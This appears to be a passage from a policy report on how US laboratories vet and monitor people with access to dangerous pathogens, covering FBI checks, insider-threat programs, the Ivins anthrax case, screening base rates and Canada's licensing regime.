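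The automatic bars exclude some people who pose no danger, and officials cannot overlook even an old conviction for tax fraud. The discretionary grounds more closely match the danger the rules are meant to prevent, and they let the government act before it can prove anything in court. However, an applicant will find an agency's suspicion much harder to rebut than a court record, especially if the evidence is secret.

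### What counts as access

The eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* requires approval for anyone who could get hold of a select agent, including people other than the microbiologists who work with it. The program defines a person as having access if he or she possesses a select agent or has "the ability to gain possession" of one. A cleaner who never opens the freezer therefore has access if the key hangs beside it.

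Laboratories have four ways to let in a cleaner or repair worker. They can use a worker who has approval, escort one who doesn't, add further locks or alarms that keep the worker from the agents, or move the agents to another registered room. A locked freezer is not enough by itself if the worker is alone in the room. In practice, many people other than scientists need approval, and the program's form has categories for janitors, computer staff, security guards and people who handle deliveries.

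An escort must have approval, know the security rules and the biological risks, and stay with the visitor continuously. The Federal Select Agent Program also expects the escort to have "the means and ability" to stop the visitor from taking or using an agent. Someone in the same room but absorbed in an experiment would not meet that standard. The laboratory must record the names of the visitor and the escort, and the time of entry.

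Someone without approval may enter the room with an escort but may not handle the agent, so a visiting scientist who wants to do an experiment needs approval even if the escort watches every step. A restricted person may also enter under escort, for example to repair equipment, if the Responsible Official agrees in advance and the laboratory locks away or removes every select agent. Firefighters and paramedics may enter without an escort in an emergency when there is no time to arrange one, and the laboratory checks afterwards that nothing is missing.

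The definition also determines who needs approval when a package arrives. Under the program's rules, the institution has not "received" the agent until the intended recipient takes possession of the package, and that recipient, or a deputy, must have approval. Ordinary post rooms therefore do not have to register, but the rule relies on unapproved staff not opening the package.

A person's approval can carry over to another registered institution. If the microbiologist wants to spend part of the year at a second registered laboratory, that laboratory can add her to its own registration under the same identifying number, without a new FBI check. Each laboratory must still decide for itself whether she has a legitimate reason to be there, because the FBI check establishes only that the law does not bar her. At the end of 2024, the program had approved 8,902 people, who held a total of 9,225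 approvals at particular institutions.

### Renewal, monitoring and appeal

The 2012 revision of the rules cut the maximum length of an approval from five years to three. The online system sends the Responsible Official four warnings, beginning 180 days before an approval expires, and the microbiologist sends the FBI a new form in the last 90 days. She does not normally have to give her fingerprints again. If her approval lapses during renewal and the renewal is cancelled, she loses access. The program can also cancel an approval early if it learns something relevant, and the university can end her access whenever it decides she no longer needs it.

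Between renewals, the FBI uses a service called Rap Back, which automatically notifies it if police arrest someone it has enrolled. Agencies can also choose to receive alerts about other events, such as new warrants or the outcome of a criminal case. The FBI also enrols every foreign-born applicant in a Homeland Security service that alerts it when new biometric records match that person.

Between renewals, this monitoring can catch many of the problems that lead to an arrest, but it rarely catches changes that leave no official record. A researcher might become addicted to a drug, fall deeply into debt or start to sympathise with a violent movement without anything new appearing in the databases. For Tier 1 agents, including the anthrax bacterium, the institution must also watch for such changes through its suitability assessment.

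If the program refuses the microbiologist, she has 180 days to appeal in writing and must explain which facts in the decision are wrong. She can also request a copy of her FBI records. She remains restricted while the program considers the appeal. Of the 18 people the FBI classed as restricted in 2024, four appealed and none succeeded. Since most restrictions follow from a court record or immigration status, an appeal can do little to help someone whose record is accurate.

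### How often the check stops someone

From the program's start to July 2024, the FBI completed 88,536 security risk assessments and classed 500 people as restricted, or roughly one for every 177 checks. The share of people restricted must be somewhat higher, since a scientist with a long career is checked several times. From 2015 to 2023 the FBI classed between 10 and 30 people as restricted each year, so the 18 in 2024 were typical. That year the program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals and approvals at more than one institution.

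In July 2024 the FBI was monitoring 2,015 people for APHIS and 8,721 for the CDC. The total of 10,736 is higher than the 8,902 approved people in the program's figures for December. People who work under both agencies may account for some of the difference.

A low refusal rate could mean that the check works or that it hardly matters. People who know they have a disqualifying conviction may never apply, and their employers may put them on other projects. Form FD-961 requires applicants to answer questions about their own history, which probably discourages some of them before the FBI sees their names. If so, the 500 are only those who misunderstood the rules, forgot something or hoped that nobody would look. But it is equally possible that very few restricted people want to work with select agents, and nobody has counted those who stayed away.

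The figures also do not show how many dangerous people the check has stopped. In 2024 almost three-quarters of the restrictions arose from immigration status or past convictions, and none from membership of a terrorist organisation. Most of those 18 people may have wanted only to do their jobs. Refusing one person who would otherwise have attacked a city could justify the whole system, but that argument rests on what might have happened. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the program keeps people in certain legal categories away from select agents, through thousands of checks a year.

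### Losses and accidents

Institutions must immediately report the theft, loss or release of a select agent. A *loss* is a failure to account for an agent. A *release* is an event that exposes a worker or lets an agent escape its main containment, such as a needle injury, a torn glove or a spill on an open bench.

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received no reports of theft and nine of loss. One institution found its missing material after reporting it. The other eight reports turned out to involve poor records, as when someone had used or destroyed a sample without updating the inventory. The program reported all nine to the FBI, together with five other matters:

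- two discoveries of an agent outside its registered room or missing from the inventory;
- a trespasser, who did not reach a registered room;
- a former employee with a connection to a loss;
- a suspected phishing email.

These incidents are fairly reassuring. They show that an inventory gives people a reason to ask where a vial went, and the explanation is usually mundane. But an inventory cannot show that a scientist removed a trace of a living organism and grew more of it, because the original vial could still be in its place with nothing apparently missing.

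Releases were much more common. The program received 273 reports, of which 231 involved exposure of a worker. Institutions gave 945 people medical attention, from monitoring of symptoms to antibiotics, and nobody fell ill. Only 69 of them worked at registered institutions. The other 876 worked at unregistered ones, often hospitals and diagnostic laboratories whose staff had handled a patient's sample before they knew it contained a select agent. The comparison is not a fair test of how careful each group is, because registered laboratories know which agents they have and prepare for them, and are a small, specialised part of medicine.

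According to the program, no laboratory worker has died since 2003 from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory, and such work has caused no reported illness among the public. This is a good record, but the regulator is reporting on its own program, and the record can't be compared with what would have happened without the rules. Personnel checks probably contributed little to it, since training and containment do far more to prevent accidents such as needle injuries.

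### Enforcement and criminal penalties

When an institution breaks the rules, the program usually first asks it to correct the problem. An institution with more serious failings can volunteer for a corrective action plan, which sets deadlines and provides technical help. If it declines, it generally has 30 days to correct the failings before its registration is at risk. The program can suspend all or part of a registration, revoke it, or refer the case to investigators who can seek civil fines.

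The select agent program seldom uses its strongest enforcement measures. In 2024 it made no suspensions or revocations and referred one institution to APHIS investigators over its inventory and records. Since 2015 it has referred between zero and seven institutions a year. Two inspectors general also run confidential hotlines, which have received no more than five reports a year over the same period. The program takes the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most institutions follow the rules. That may be right, but the program also relies on institutions to report their own accidents, which gives it a reason to avoid punishing those that do.

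Under the U.S. Code, a restricted person who knowingly ships, possesses or receives a listed human pathogen or toxin can go to prison for up to ten years, unless the work is an authorised government activity. Anyone who knowingly possesses a select agent without the required registration can go to prison for up to five years, as can anyone who transfers one to a person they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, is not registered. A separate law on smallpox sets a minimum sentence of 25 years for possessing the virus without the health secretary's authority. It also covers derivatives containing more than 85 percent of the virus's gene sequence.

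For a time, a numbering error left some agents, including ricin, out of the criminal law. Congress had identified the agents by referring to the parts of the regulations that listed them, rather than by naming them. According to a 2019 committee report of the U.S. Congress, the law referred to two numbered sections from 2004. The health department then issued its final rules with the sections in a different order, and neither of those two sections contained the list of agents that only the department regulates. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a ricin charge for this reason. Congress fixed the law the next year by referring to the whole set of regulations.

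The most famous prosecution of an American pathogen researcher in this period had little to do with these offences. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, who studied plague at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of the bacterium were missing. Dozens of federal agents went to Lubbock. Butler then told them he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but he later withdrew that statement.

Prosecutors charged him with 69 offences. A jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials but convicted him on 47 counts. Three of those concerned a shipment of plague samples to Tanzania, and most of the rest concerned money from research contracts. He received two years in prison. Many scientists thought the government had punished a respected colleague for reporting a problem. The leaders of the National Academies, the country's most prominent scientific bodies, warned the Attorney General that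 the case could discourage others from working on dangerous pathogens.

The select agent rules rely on prompt reports of missing material, and Butler's defenders had a point that a scientist who expects prosecution has reason to keep searching the freezer for another week before telling anyone. Prosecutors could fairly reply that missing plague is a serious matter and that the jury found real offences. The 2024 reports of losses suggest that laboratories do now report even trivial discrepancies.

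### Live anthrax by courier

In May 2015 a company in Maryland found live anthrax spores in a sample that was supposed to contain only dead ones. The sample had come from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army facility in Utah that prepared anthrax for developing and testing detection equipment. Workers irradiated the spores to kill them, tested a portion to check that nothing grew, and sent the material to other laboratories. For about a decade, some shipments had contained live spores, and more than a hundred laboratories in the United States and abroad had received them.

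No check on individuals would have prevented this. The Army's staff were authorised to work with anthrax, and there was no sign that anyone wanted to cause harm. The Army shipped live spores because the radiation did not reliably kill all of them and the tests afterwards sometimes missed the survivors. Because the rules do not cover dead organisms, the recipients did not need registration, FBI clearance or special containment for what they believed was harmless material.

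In response, the government now requires laboratories to show that their method of killing an agent works under their own conditions, and requires the Responsible Official to investigate any failure. The case is a warning not to expect too much from vetting, because the biggest known escape from the control system came from a secure government facility with cleared staff, and the people involved did not know they were breaking the rules.

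### What the rules cost research

Compliance takes money and staff time, because people have to write plans, keep logs, escort workers such as electricians, and wait for approvals. One group of researchers tried to measure how much research the country loses as a result, though this is difficult to estimate.

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) compared scientific publications on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus, both select agents, from before and after the two laws. For comparison, it also covered *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and other infections but is not on the list. If output had changed in the same way for all three, the laws would have been an unlikely explanation.

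The laws did not drive scientists out of the field as a whole. After 2002, more papers on anthrax and Ebola appeared, more authors wrote them, and more institutions worked together. But federal funding rose even faster. The researchers estimated that the research money behind each paper increased two- to fivefold. They interpreted this as a loss of efficiency caused partly by the new security requirements.

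The result is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of the rules. Congress tightened the law in the same period that it greatly increased biodefence funding after the anthrax letters. Some of that money built laboratories, trained newcomers or paid for vaccine and drug development, none of which quickly leads to a paper. A field that suddenly receives several times its previous budget may well produce fewer papers per dollar even without new regulations, because the best projects already had funding. Comparison with *Klebsiella* research helps to rule out general changes in scientific publishing, but that research did not receive a similar increase in funding, so the comparison cannot show how the extra money alone would have affected output.

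A better comparison would be an organism that got a similar surge of funding but stayed off the list, or one that joined or left the list while its funding held steady. The removal of three *Brucella* species in January 2025 is close to the second case. If *Brucella* vaccine research becomes noticeably cheaper or more common over the next few years, and research on similar listed bacteria does not, that would be decent evidence that the rules were the obstacle.

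Paper counts also leave out scientists who chose another organism to avoid the paperwork, foreign collaborators who could not get visas in time, and any thefts or accidents that the laws prevented. The estimate of two to five times is best read as an upper range for how much more expensive each paper became while the rules, the funding boom and a great deal of construction coincided.

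## Judging whether a cleared person stays reliable

After the microbiologist passes the FBI check, her university must still decide whether to trust her with anthrax, a Tier 1 agent, and must keep reconsidering that decision for as long as she has access.

People in this field often confuse eligibility, suitability and reliability. *Eligibility* means that nothing on a person's record disqualifies them by law. *Suitability* is an institution's own judgement, based on things like references and past work, that a person deserves trust. *Reliability* is whether they continue to deserve it, which an institution can only find out by paying attention over time. The select agent rules use "suitability" for both the initial and the ongoing judgement, while the military prefers "reliability".

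A person can pass one of these tests and fail another. A scientist with an old conviction for tax fraud is ineligible even if her colleagues trust her. An applicant with a clean record is eligible, but he may be unsuitable if two former supervisors say he lent out his key card and filled in safety logs from memory. Someone else may raise no concerns when she starts, then begin drinking heavily after a divorce four years later.

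People can also become unreliable without meaning any harm. *Bridging Science and Security for Biological Research* (Berger, Roderick and colleagues, 2014), the report of a meeting between universities and the FBI, describes a researcher who left Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory in 2009 with 22 stolen vials of Ebola genetic material. He was moving to a fellowship at NIH and did not want to restart his research from scratch.

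### What an institution must do for Tier 1 agents

The eCFR's *§ 121.11 Security* requires an institution's security plan to describe how the institution will assess people before they get access, how it will keep assessing them afterwards, and how its Responsible Official will share relevant information with its safety and security staff. The ongoing assessment must include monitoring, reports by staff on themselves and each other, and training in how to make those reports. The regulation does not define a suitable person or specify what evidence the institution should collect.

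The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* (2022) fills some of that gap, though it is only advice. Its examples of an insider threat are an impostor who joins a laboratory to steal from it, a scientist whom outsiders coerce or manipulate, and a scientist who had honest reasons for access but misuses it after an upheaval in their life. Checks before access might expose the impostor, but a scientist who comes under pressure or goes through an upheaval later could pass them all honestly.

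For the pre-access assessment, the university might confirm the microbiologist's past jobs, degrees and professional licences. It might also search local criminal records for lesser offences that do not affect the FBI check. It can ask former supervisors and colleagues about her honesty, judgement and emotional stability, and whether anything would make her easy to coerce. The program wants institutions to judge the "whole person", so an old arrest matters less if she mentioned it herself and has worked well since, and more if she tried to hide it. An interview lets her explain anything odd or missing.

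For laboratory heads and other supervisors, the guidance also suggests looking at past complaints, exit interviews with departing staff, and how well the person retains staff. This seems shrewd, because junior staff often see the most of how a laboratory head behaves but have good reason to keep quiet while they still need a reference.

Much of the rest is optional. The Federal Select Agent Program confirms in its FAQ that the rules don't require drug tests or credit reports, though an institution may use both where the law allows. State employment laws differ, and Berger and colleagues report that former employers often say little about applicants, especially those who are not US citizens, because they fear being sued. Two universities could therefore judge the same person on quite different evidence and both comply with the rules.

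The program recommends dividing the work between two officials. A *certifying official*, ideally someone outside the microbiologist's chain of command such as a human resources specialist or an occupational health doctor, gathers the information and certifies that each person meets the institution's requirements. A *reviewer*, perhaps a lawyer or security professional, monitors the whole scheme and gives the Responsible Official a second perspective on decisions about access. An institution that can't spare anyone may let the Responsible Official act as the reviewer, but the Responsible Official then has no second perspective.

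Once the microbiologist has access, she must report anything about herself that could affect her work, and her colleagues must do the same about her. The Federal Select Agent Program gives examples of what to report:

- a marked decline in someone's work, or a sharp rise in mistakes or risk-taking;
- unexplained absences, unjustified anger or signs of alcohol or drug abuse;
- threats, even implied ones, against colleagues, the institution or the public;
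- laboratory work that doesn't match the official project;
- unauthorised work outside normal hours.

Some of these are signs that a person needs help, and others are close to evidence of a crime. The university may add annual performance reviews, health evaluations and new criminal record checks. It must also hold a yearly briefing on insider threats for everyone on its registration, including staff who never work with a Tier 1 agent.

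Limiting access is a separate precaution. The program suggests sorting staff into those who currently don't need the agent, those who need it only during working hours, and those who need it at any time. The regulation requires the Responsible Official, or a deputy, to approve anyone who enters the laboratory or storage area outside normal business hours.

If the university receives a worrying report, it can suspend the microbiologist's access while it investigates. If it decides she is unsuitable, it ends her access to Tier 1 agents and immediately tells the CDC or APHIS why, but it may let her keep working with less dangerous agents. If it discovers she has become a restricted person, it must immediately end her access to all select agents.

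The program also encourages institutions to let people temporarily step back from work with select agents, for example during a long illness. The institution does not have to report this to the government. That makes it easier for people to say they are in trouble, because a difficult few months need not appear on their federal record.

The microbiologist has a right to appeal if the government refuses her access after the FBI check, but the rules give her no such right if her university finds her unsuitable. The university's judgement is vaguer and may harm her career just as much. The guidance only suggests that institutions consider an appeal procedure.

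Federal inspectors spend little effort second-guessing individual decisions. At a minimum, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, they look for a formal description of the institution's scheme for judging reliability and check that everyone involved has been enrolled and trained. They also read the institution's records and interview staff. Such an inspection can show that a scheme exists, but it is much less likely to show whether the decisions made under it are sound.

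### The Army's stricter program

The US Army runs a formal personnel reliability program for people who handle select agents. The Army began writing rules for biological work after the anthrax letters of 2001, drawing on its existing program for chemical agents. Berger and colleagues reproduce the main provisions of a version that took effect in April 2009. The table compares them with the Tier 1 rules, which also apply to universities.

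| | Tier 1 rules | Army program, 2009 version |
|---|---|---|
| Medical history | The institution decides whether to ask about it | Officials review it, and a candidate who refuses permission is normally ineligible |
| Drug tests | Optional | Part of continuing evaluation |
| Past drug abuse | The law bars current users, and the institution judges the rest | Abuse in the five years before the first interview normally disqualifies, as does trafficking in the past 15 |
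| Mental health | No specific review required | A suicide attempt or threat leads to a mental health assessment, and officials can disqualify someone whose condition impairs judgement |
| Later checks | The institution chooses its methods | Periodic reinvestigation, and evaluation by supervisors, colleagues and medical staff |

Some of these rules allow a disqualified person to qualify later. A person diagnosed with alcohol abuse, but not dependence, can enter the program after treatment, a psychological evaluation and a year of aftercare. A request for an exception to one of the mandatory bars has to go up through the Army's chain of command.

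The certifying official also judges attitude. The regulation lists arrogance, inflexibility, suspiciousness, hostility and extreme moods as signs of a poor attitude, and habitual traffic violations as a sign of contempt for the law. Applying this list strictly would exclude a fair number of distinguished scientists. Berger and colleagues similarly say that the traits that worry security officials may also make people creative in research.

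An army can ask more of its people than a university can. It already investigates many of them for access to secrets, employs its own doctors and can give other work to those it removes. A university that demanded psychiatric records from a doctoral student might breach state law, and she could avoid the demand by studying a different organism.

### Bruce Ivins

Most arguments about reliability come back to Bruce Ivins, whom the government blames for the anthrax letters. Ivins had worked for more than 20 years on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. According to the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), by 2007 genetic tests had traced the spores in the letters to a single batch, RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and looked after.

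He was also alone in that laboratory late at night and at weekends in the days before each of the two mailings. He did not make a habit of this before or afterwards, and he could not give investigators a good reason for it. The investigators used alibis, notebooks and judgements about technical skill to rule out everyone else with access to the batch, including people at two other laboratories that had received samples. He killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors prepared to seek an indictment. In February 2010 the department closed the case and concluded that he had acted alone.

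No jury ever tested that conclusion, and the scientific evidence for it soon looked weaker. At the FBI's request, a National Research Council committee examined the bureau's laboratory work. The National Academies' *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic evidence was consistent with a link between Ivins's batch and the letters but did not settle where the anthrax came from. The Justice Department had called the tests conclusive, but according to NPR's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011), the committee said the science alone could not prove Ivins guilty. Even a perfect match would have traced the anthrax only to a flask, so the case against Ivins himself always depended on his hours, his behaviour and ruling out other people.

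A month later a second report appeared, on Ivins's mental health. A federal judge had authorised a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists to study his sealed medical records, which went back to 1978, two years before the institute hired him. The panel concluded that his long history of mental problems should have disqualified him from working with dangerous pathogens. Good Morning America's *2001 Anthrax Attacks Preventable* quotes the panel's finding that the disqualifying information was "readily available in the medical record", had anyone pursued it. According to The Washington Times (2011), Ivins had not disclosed his illness on medical forms and officials had not followed up on his troubling behaviour.

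The signs were obvious. Berger and colleagues record that he carried a pistol illegally as an undergraduate, was armed when he defended his thesis, and stalked a fellow student and later two laboratory technicians at the institute. The Justice Department adds that he twice burgled chapter houses of a sorority he was obsessed with, and that one of his psychiatrists had called him homicidal.

The panel's report warrants caution, partly because its chairman had consulted for the FBI on the anthrax investigation, as CBS News reported. The panel was also reading the files of a man the government had already named as the killer, and warning signs look clearer in hindsight. The emptywheel blog post *New Standard for Justice* (2011) objected to treating a psychiatric study of a dead man as proof of guilt, which is fair, since he could not answer it.

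Whether or not Ivins mailed the letters, an employer who knew that he had stalked two colleagues and that a psychiatrist thought him homicidal should not have given him unsupervised access to anthrax. The institute didn't have to predict terrorism to act on that information. It needed only to make someone responsible for asking about such problems and acting on the answers.

The institute also had more basic problems keeping track of its staff and materials. ProPublica's *Secret Reports* describes a security review by Sandia, a national laboratory, which found that the personnel database omitted 213 of the institute's employees and still included 80 who had left. Without an accurate record of who worked there, the institute was poorly placed to judge its employees' reliability. Someone had also left a test tube of Ivins's spores in a refrigerator in another building for weeks.

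It is hard to say whether today's rules would have stopped Ivins. His friends might have given him warm references, and a senior scientist with long experiments to run would probably have received permission to work at night. Peer reporting seems more likely to have worked, since the stalking involved colleagues. The Army's program offers only weak evidence. Ivins still had an office at the institute when agents searched it in November 2007, years after the Army had begun to tighten its rules, but the version described above took effect after his death.

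### The dispute over a national program

After the government publicly accused Ivins in August 2008, the obvious proposal was to extend something like the Army's program to every laboratory with select agents. Neither of the two advisory bodies that reported in 2009 favoured imposing the military model on universities.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on the misuse of biological research, had spent more than two years consulting security experts. According to Berger and colleagues, the board thought that good management and a culture of responsibility would do more than federal screening. It proposed practices that institutions could adopt but advised the government not to impose them uniformly on universities, partly because state laws and institutional policies differ. It also advised against using mental assessments, drug and alcohol tests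 or lie detectors to judge reliability. In its view, psychological tests can identify major disorders, but finding someone who intends harm is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) started from six principles. Some were reasons to be cautious about adding burdens, such as the principle that research on these agents is essential to the national interest. Others supported stricter rules for fewer agents, because laboratories and agents differ and the program should concentrate on agents that someone might use as a weapon. The government moved in that direction when it created Tier 1.

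The case for formal screening is still serious. Informal judgement works badly when nobody wants a confrontation and when people move between employers. Berger and colleagues describe a hospital technician who worked at ten hospitals in eight states over four years while stealing painkillers in a way that infected more than 40 patients with hepatitis C. Several hospitals dismissed him, but often nobody passed the information on. A national program could have required them to share it. Formal rules also protect a colleague who raises a concern, because she is only doing what the rules require. Nuclear weapons laboratories have vetted scientists since the 1940s and still do research.

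The objections concern what such a program would look for. Participants at the meeting that Berger and colleagues describe pointed out that, apart from certain personality disorders, researchers have not tied particular psychological conditions to particular threats. Nobody knows how common these conditions are among scientists, so finding one in an individual reveals little. Judging whether someone may become violent also requires current information about their circumstances, which a periodic test can't supply. Good scientists may also avoid a field in which their employer reads their medical history.

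People who fear losing their careers also have a reason to hide an illness or avoid treatment, and Ivins had left his illness off the forms. A program that counts every diagnosis against someone may get less information than one that offers help.

The government compromised in October 2012. *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), a rule published in the Federal Register, made suitability assessment compulsory only for Tier 1 agents and let each institution design its own. Advocates of screening won a legal duty to assess people before and during access, while their opponents avoided a national standard, compulsory psychological tests and a federal official deciding who is trustworthy.

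Universities were free to design these programs themselves, but at a meeting the following year their representatives asked for information on how to do so. Berger and colleagues report that administrators struggled to work out what evidence to consider. Several institutions set up threat assessment teams of lawyers, human resources staff, police and occupational health specialists.

Nobody has a good way to tell whether any of this works. Participants at the meeting suggested counting the problems that staff report, among other measures, but a rise could mean either that people trust the scheme or that conditions in the laboratory are getting worse. Insider attacks are so rare that even a useless program could go twenty years without one.

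### The arithmetic of rare threats

The same rarity makes screening very inaccurate. Suppose that 10,000 people have clearance, which is close to the real number, and that one of them is malicious. Suppose also that a test catches 90 percent of malicious people and wrongly flags only 5 percent of everyone else, which is generous given what the advisory board said about detecting intent.

The test would flag 5 percent of the 9,999 innocent people, or about 500. It would also have a 90 percent chance of flagging the malicious one. The probability that a flagged person is malicious is therefore

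0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.05 × 9,999) ≈ 0.9 ÷ 500.9 ≈ 0.002, or about 0.2 percent.

An official would have to investigate more than 550 flagged people, on average, to find one malicious person. The test would also have a one in ten chance of missing a malicious person. A better test would help, but it would have to be extremely accurate before a flag was strong evidence of malice. The table keeps the 90 percent detection rate and changes only the rate of false alarms.

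| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number flagged out of 9,999 | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 47% |

Even with a test that wrongly flags only one innocent person in 10,000, a flag would be right slightly less than half the time. With ten malicious people instead of one, a flag from the original test would still be right less than 2 percent of the time.

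A biological attack might kill so many people that removing 500 innocent scientists would be justified, if removing them were the only option and the test really worked this well. But those 500 would be one in twenty of the country's authorised specialists, including people who develop vaccines against these agents, and society would lose their work whether or not an attacker existed. The argument for using the test is much stronger if a flag leads only to a conversation or a closer look. An independent second test of the same quality would reduce the false alarms from 500 to about 25, although in practice two psychological tests would probably make many of the same mistakes.

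The anthrax investigation illustrates what false alarms do to people. According to the Justice Department, investigators looked into 1,040 people, more than 400 of them in depth. In August 2002, their interest in Steven Hatfill, another former researcher at the institute, became widely known. He had had access there to the strain used in the attacks, seemed to know how someone might spread anthrax by post, and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats it. But people in biodefence often devise attack scenarios for training, and he was taking the drug for a persistent infection. The FBI eventually ruled him out because he had never had access to the rooms that held Ivins's batch.

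The psychiatric panel that found Ivins's history disqualifying did not believe that a test could identify the next attacker either. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of the panel's members thought that a profile of a bioterrorist exists.

### Reports from colleagues and working in pairs

Reports about conduct can raise the probability much more in the same calculation because they can be far more specific. The imaginary test flags a malicious person 18 times as often as an innocent one (90 percent versus 5 percent), so a flag raises the probability from one in 10,000 to roughly one in 550. If a colleague found the microbiologist growing a culture unrelated to her project and she lied about it, and that behavior were a thousand times as common among malicious people as among innocent ones, the probability would rise to about 9 percent. The thousand is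 invented, but an employer can learn much more from a specific and unusual act than from a personality trait that thousands of harmless people share.

Co-workers can also notice warning signs as they happen. Berger and colleagues describe a hospital worker in Missouri who deliberately infected his own son with HIV in 1992. He had routine access to contaminated blood, and co-workers said he would threaten to inject people with it when he was angry. A records check would not have found those threats, but a supervisor who heard about them could have acted without knowing whether he meant them.

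Most reports will still concern people who are ill, unhappy or careless, which is fine if the response is proportionate. Helping a technician who has started drinking prevents accidents, which are much more common than attacks. The system fails if staff think a report will ruin a friend or be held against the person who made it. The Federal Select Agent Program therefore recommends confidential reporting channels, protection from retaliation and a plan for handling false reports. A laboratory also has to guard against reports made mainly because someone is foreign, awkward or unpopular.

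A *two-person rule*, which forbids anyone to work alone with an agent, avoids the base-rate problem because nobody has to guess who is dangerous. It applies equally to all 10,000 people without accusing any of them. An attacker must recruit the second person, deceive them or act when they are not looking. If the institute had applied such a rule to Ivins's laboratory, he would have had to break it to spend those nights there alone, or explain his presence to whoever was with him.

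The two-person rule has weaknesses. A scientist might take a trace of an organism during an ordinary shift while a colleague was looking elsewhere. The colleague also has to understand the work well enough to notice something odd. Pairing takes staff time and may mean clearing more people, each of whom adds slightly to the insider risk, though a companion can summon help after an accident. The federal security requirements for Tier 1 agents do not include a two-person rule. They require approval for work outside normal hours, so fewer people can be alone with an agent at night, but someone with that approval can still work alone.

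## Pathogen access rules in other countries

The American rules combine a list of agents, permission for the institution and a government check on every person with access. Other governments worry about much the same organisms but combine these parts differently. Canada licenses work according to how dangerous the organism is, even if it is not on a list. The United Kingdom's security law has a list but no licence, so laboratories tell the government what they hold, and ministers can exclude a particular person. Australia checks even people who see only the paperwork for its most sensitive agents, and Denmark's licences cover equipment as well as organisms. Designers of vetted access to AI could copy these choices instead of the American ones.

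### Canada: licences by level of danger

The Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009) has, since December 2015, required a licence to knowingly possess, produce, store, transfer or import a human pathogen. A microorganism counts as a human pathogen if it is listed in a public registry or, if unlisted, belongs to one of three risk groups. The table gives the Act's definitions and the maximum length of a licence, which is set by the Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2015).

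| | Risk to individuals | Risk to public health | Effective treatment and prevention | Longest licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Group 2 | Moderate | Low | Available | 5 years |
| Risk Group 3 | High | Low | Usually available | 3 years (5 for prions, which are infectious proteins) |
| Risk Group 4 | High | High | Not usually available | 1 year |

Risk Group 2 is broad, so the Act covers many kinds of laboratory that the American program does not. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada strengthens oversight and security* (2026) mentions vaccine development and food-industry quality control, for example. Laboratories that only run tests are exempt if they do not grow the organism or grow it only in a sealed container. This exemption does not apply to prions or to agents that require security clearance. The Act bans work outright with only one pathogen, the smallpox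 virus.

A Canadian licence can cover a whole risk group instead of particular organisms. A laboratory with such a licence can probably start work on another organism in that group with less paperwork than an American university, which would have to amend its registration.

### How Canada reaches unlisted organisms

Suppose the microbiologist moves to Toronto and plans to alter a harmless bacterium so that it can cause serious disease. The new bacterium is not on any list because it does not exist yet. Under the American rules, she might not need permission if she used nothing from a listed agent. Under the Canadian Act, altering or synthesising a pathogen counts as producing it, and the new bacterium would be a human pathogen if it met the definition of Risk Group 2 or above, so she would need a licence before making it.

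The scientist who wants to make an unlisted organism will probably be the first to decide which risk group it belongs to. She may get it wrong in good faith, since nobody can reliably predict from an unfamiliar genome how dangerous an organism will be. The Act makes some allowance for this by punishing only people who knowingly work without a licence. Someone who accidentally makes a pathogen during otherwise lawful work must tell the health minister without delay, then destroy it or send it to a licensed laboratory. If the pathogen is in the registry, a court cannot convict anyone of an offence involving it unless, at the time, the registry was reasonably accessible and showed the pathogen's risk group.

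These protections partly answer the objection that a criminal law without a list is unfair to scientists. They also make the law harder to enforce against someone who claims to have thought his virus was mild. The rule therefore depends mostly on people who want to comply, though so does much laboratory regulation.

The registry is easier to change than the American list, whose latest review took almost five years. The health minister can update the registry without the usual procedure for making regulations. If an update leaves a laboratory holding material it has no licence for, the laboratory has 30 days to obtain a licence, transfer the material or dispose of it.

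### Plans and notices for risky research

Before issuing a licence for scientific research, the minister must establish that the applicant has a plan for managing biosafety and biosecurity risks. Anderson-Samways and Acharya explain that the applicant must assess the risks, including by identifying research that could be dual-use, and set out how to control them from the planning of a project to the use and publication of its results. The government checks that the institution has a way to notice worrying experiments, so it does not have to judge every experiment itself.

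Scientists must also give written notice when they intend to

- make a pathogen more virulent or otherwise more able to cause disease;
- make it spread more easily between people;
- make it more resistant to treatment or prevention;
- make a toxin more toxic.

This duty applies to every human pathogen, so it covers experiments on mild viruses as well as Ebola. But the notice goes to the licence holder and the institution's *biological safety officer*, roughly the counterpart of an American Responsible Official, and the Canadian regulations do not require either of them to approve the work or tell the government about it. The United States, by contrast, requires federal approval for its restricted experiments, but only if they involve listed agents.

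A March 2026 amendment requires the institution to tell the minister without delay when someone has made a pathogen less dangerous. The likely reason is that the organism may then qualify for lighter rules.

Canada also protects people who report mishaps. Prosecutors cannot use a required report of a release, an infection or a missing pathogen against the person who made it, unless that person knowingly gave false information or is accused of wanton or reckless disregard for safety. Such a rule might have reassured the American scientists alarmed by Thomas Butler's prosecution.

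### Who needs a Canadian security clearance

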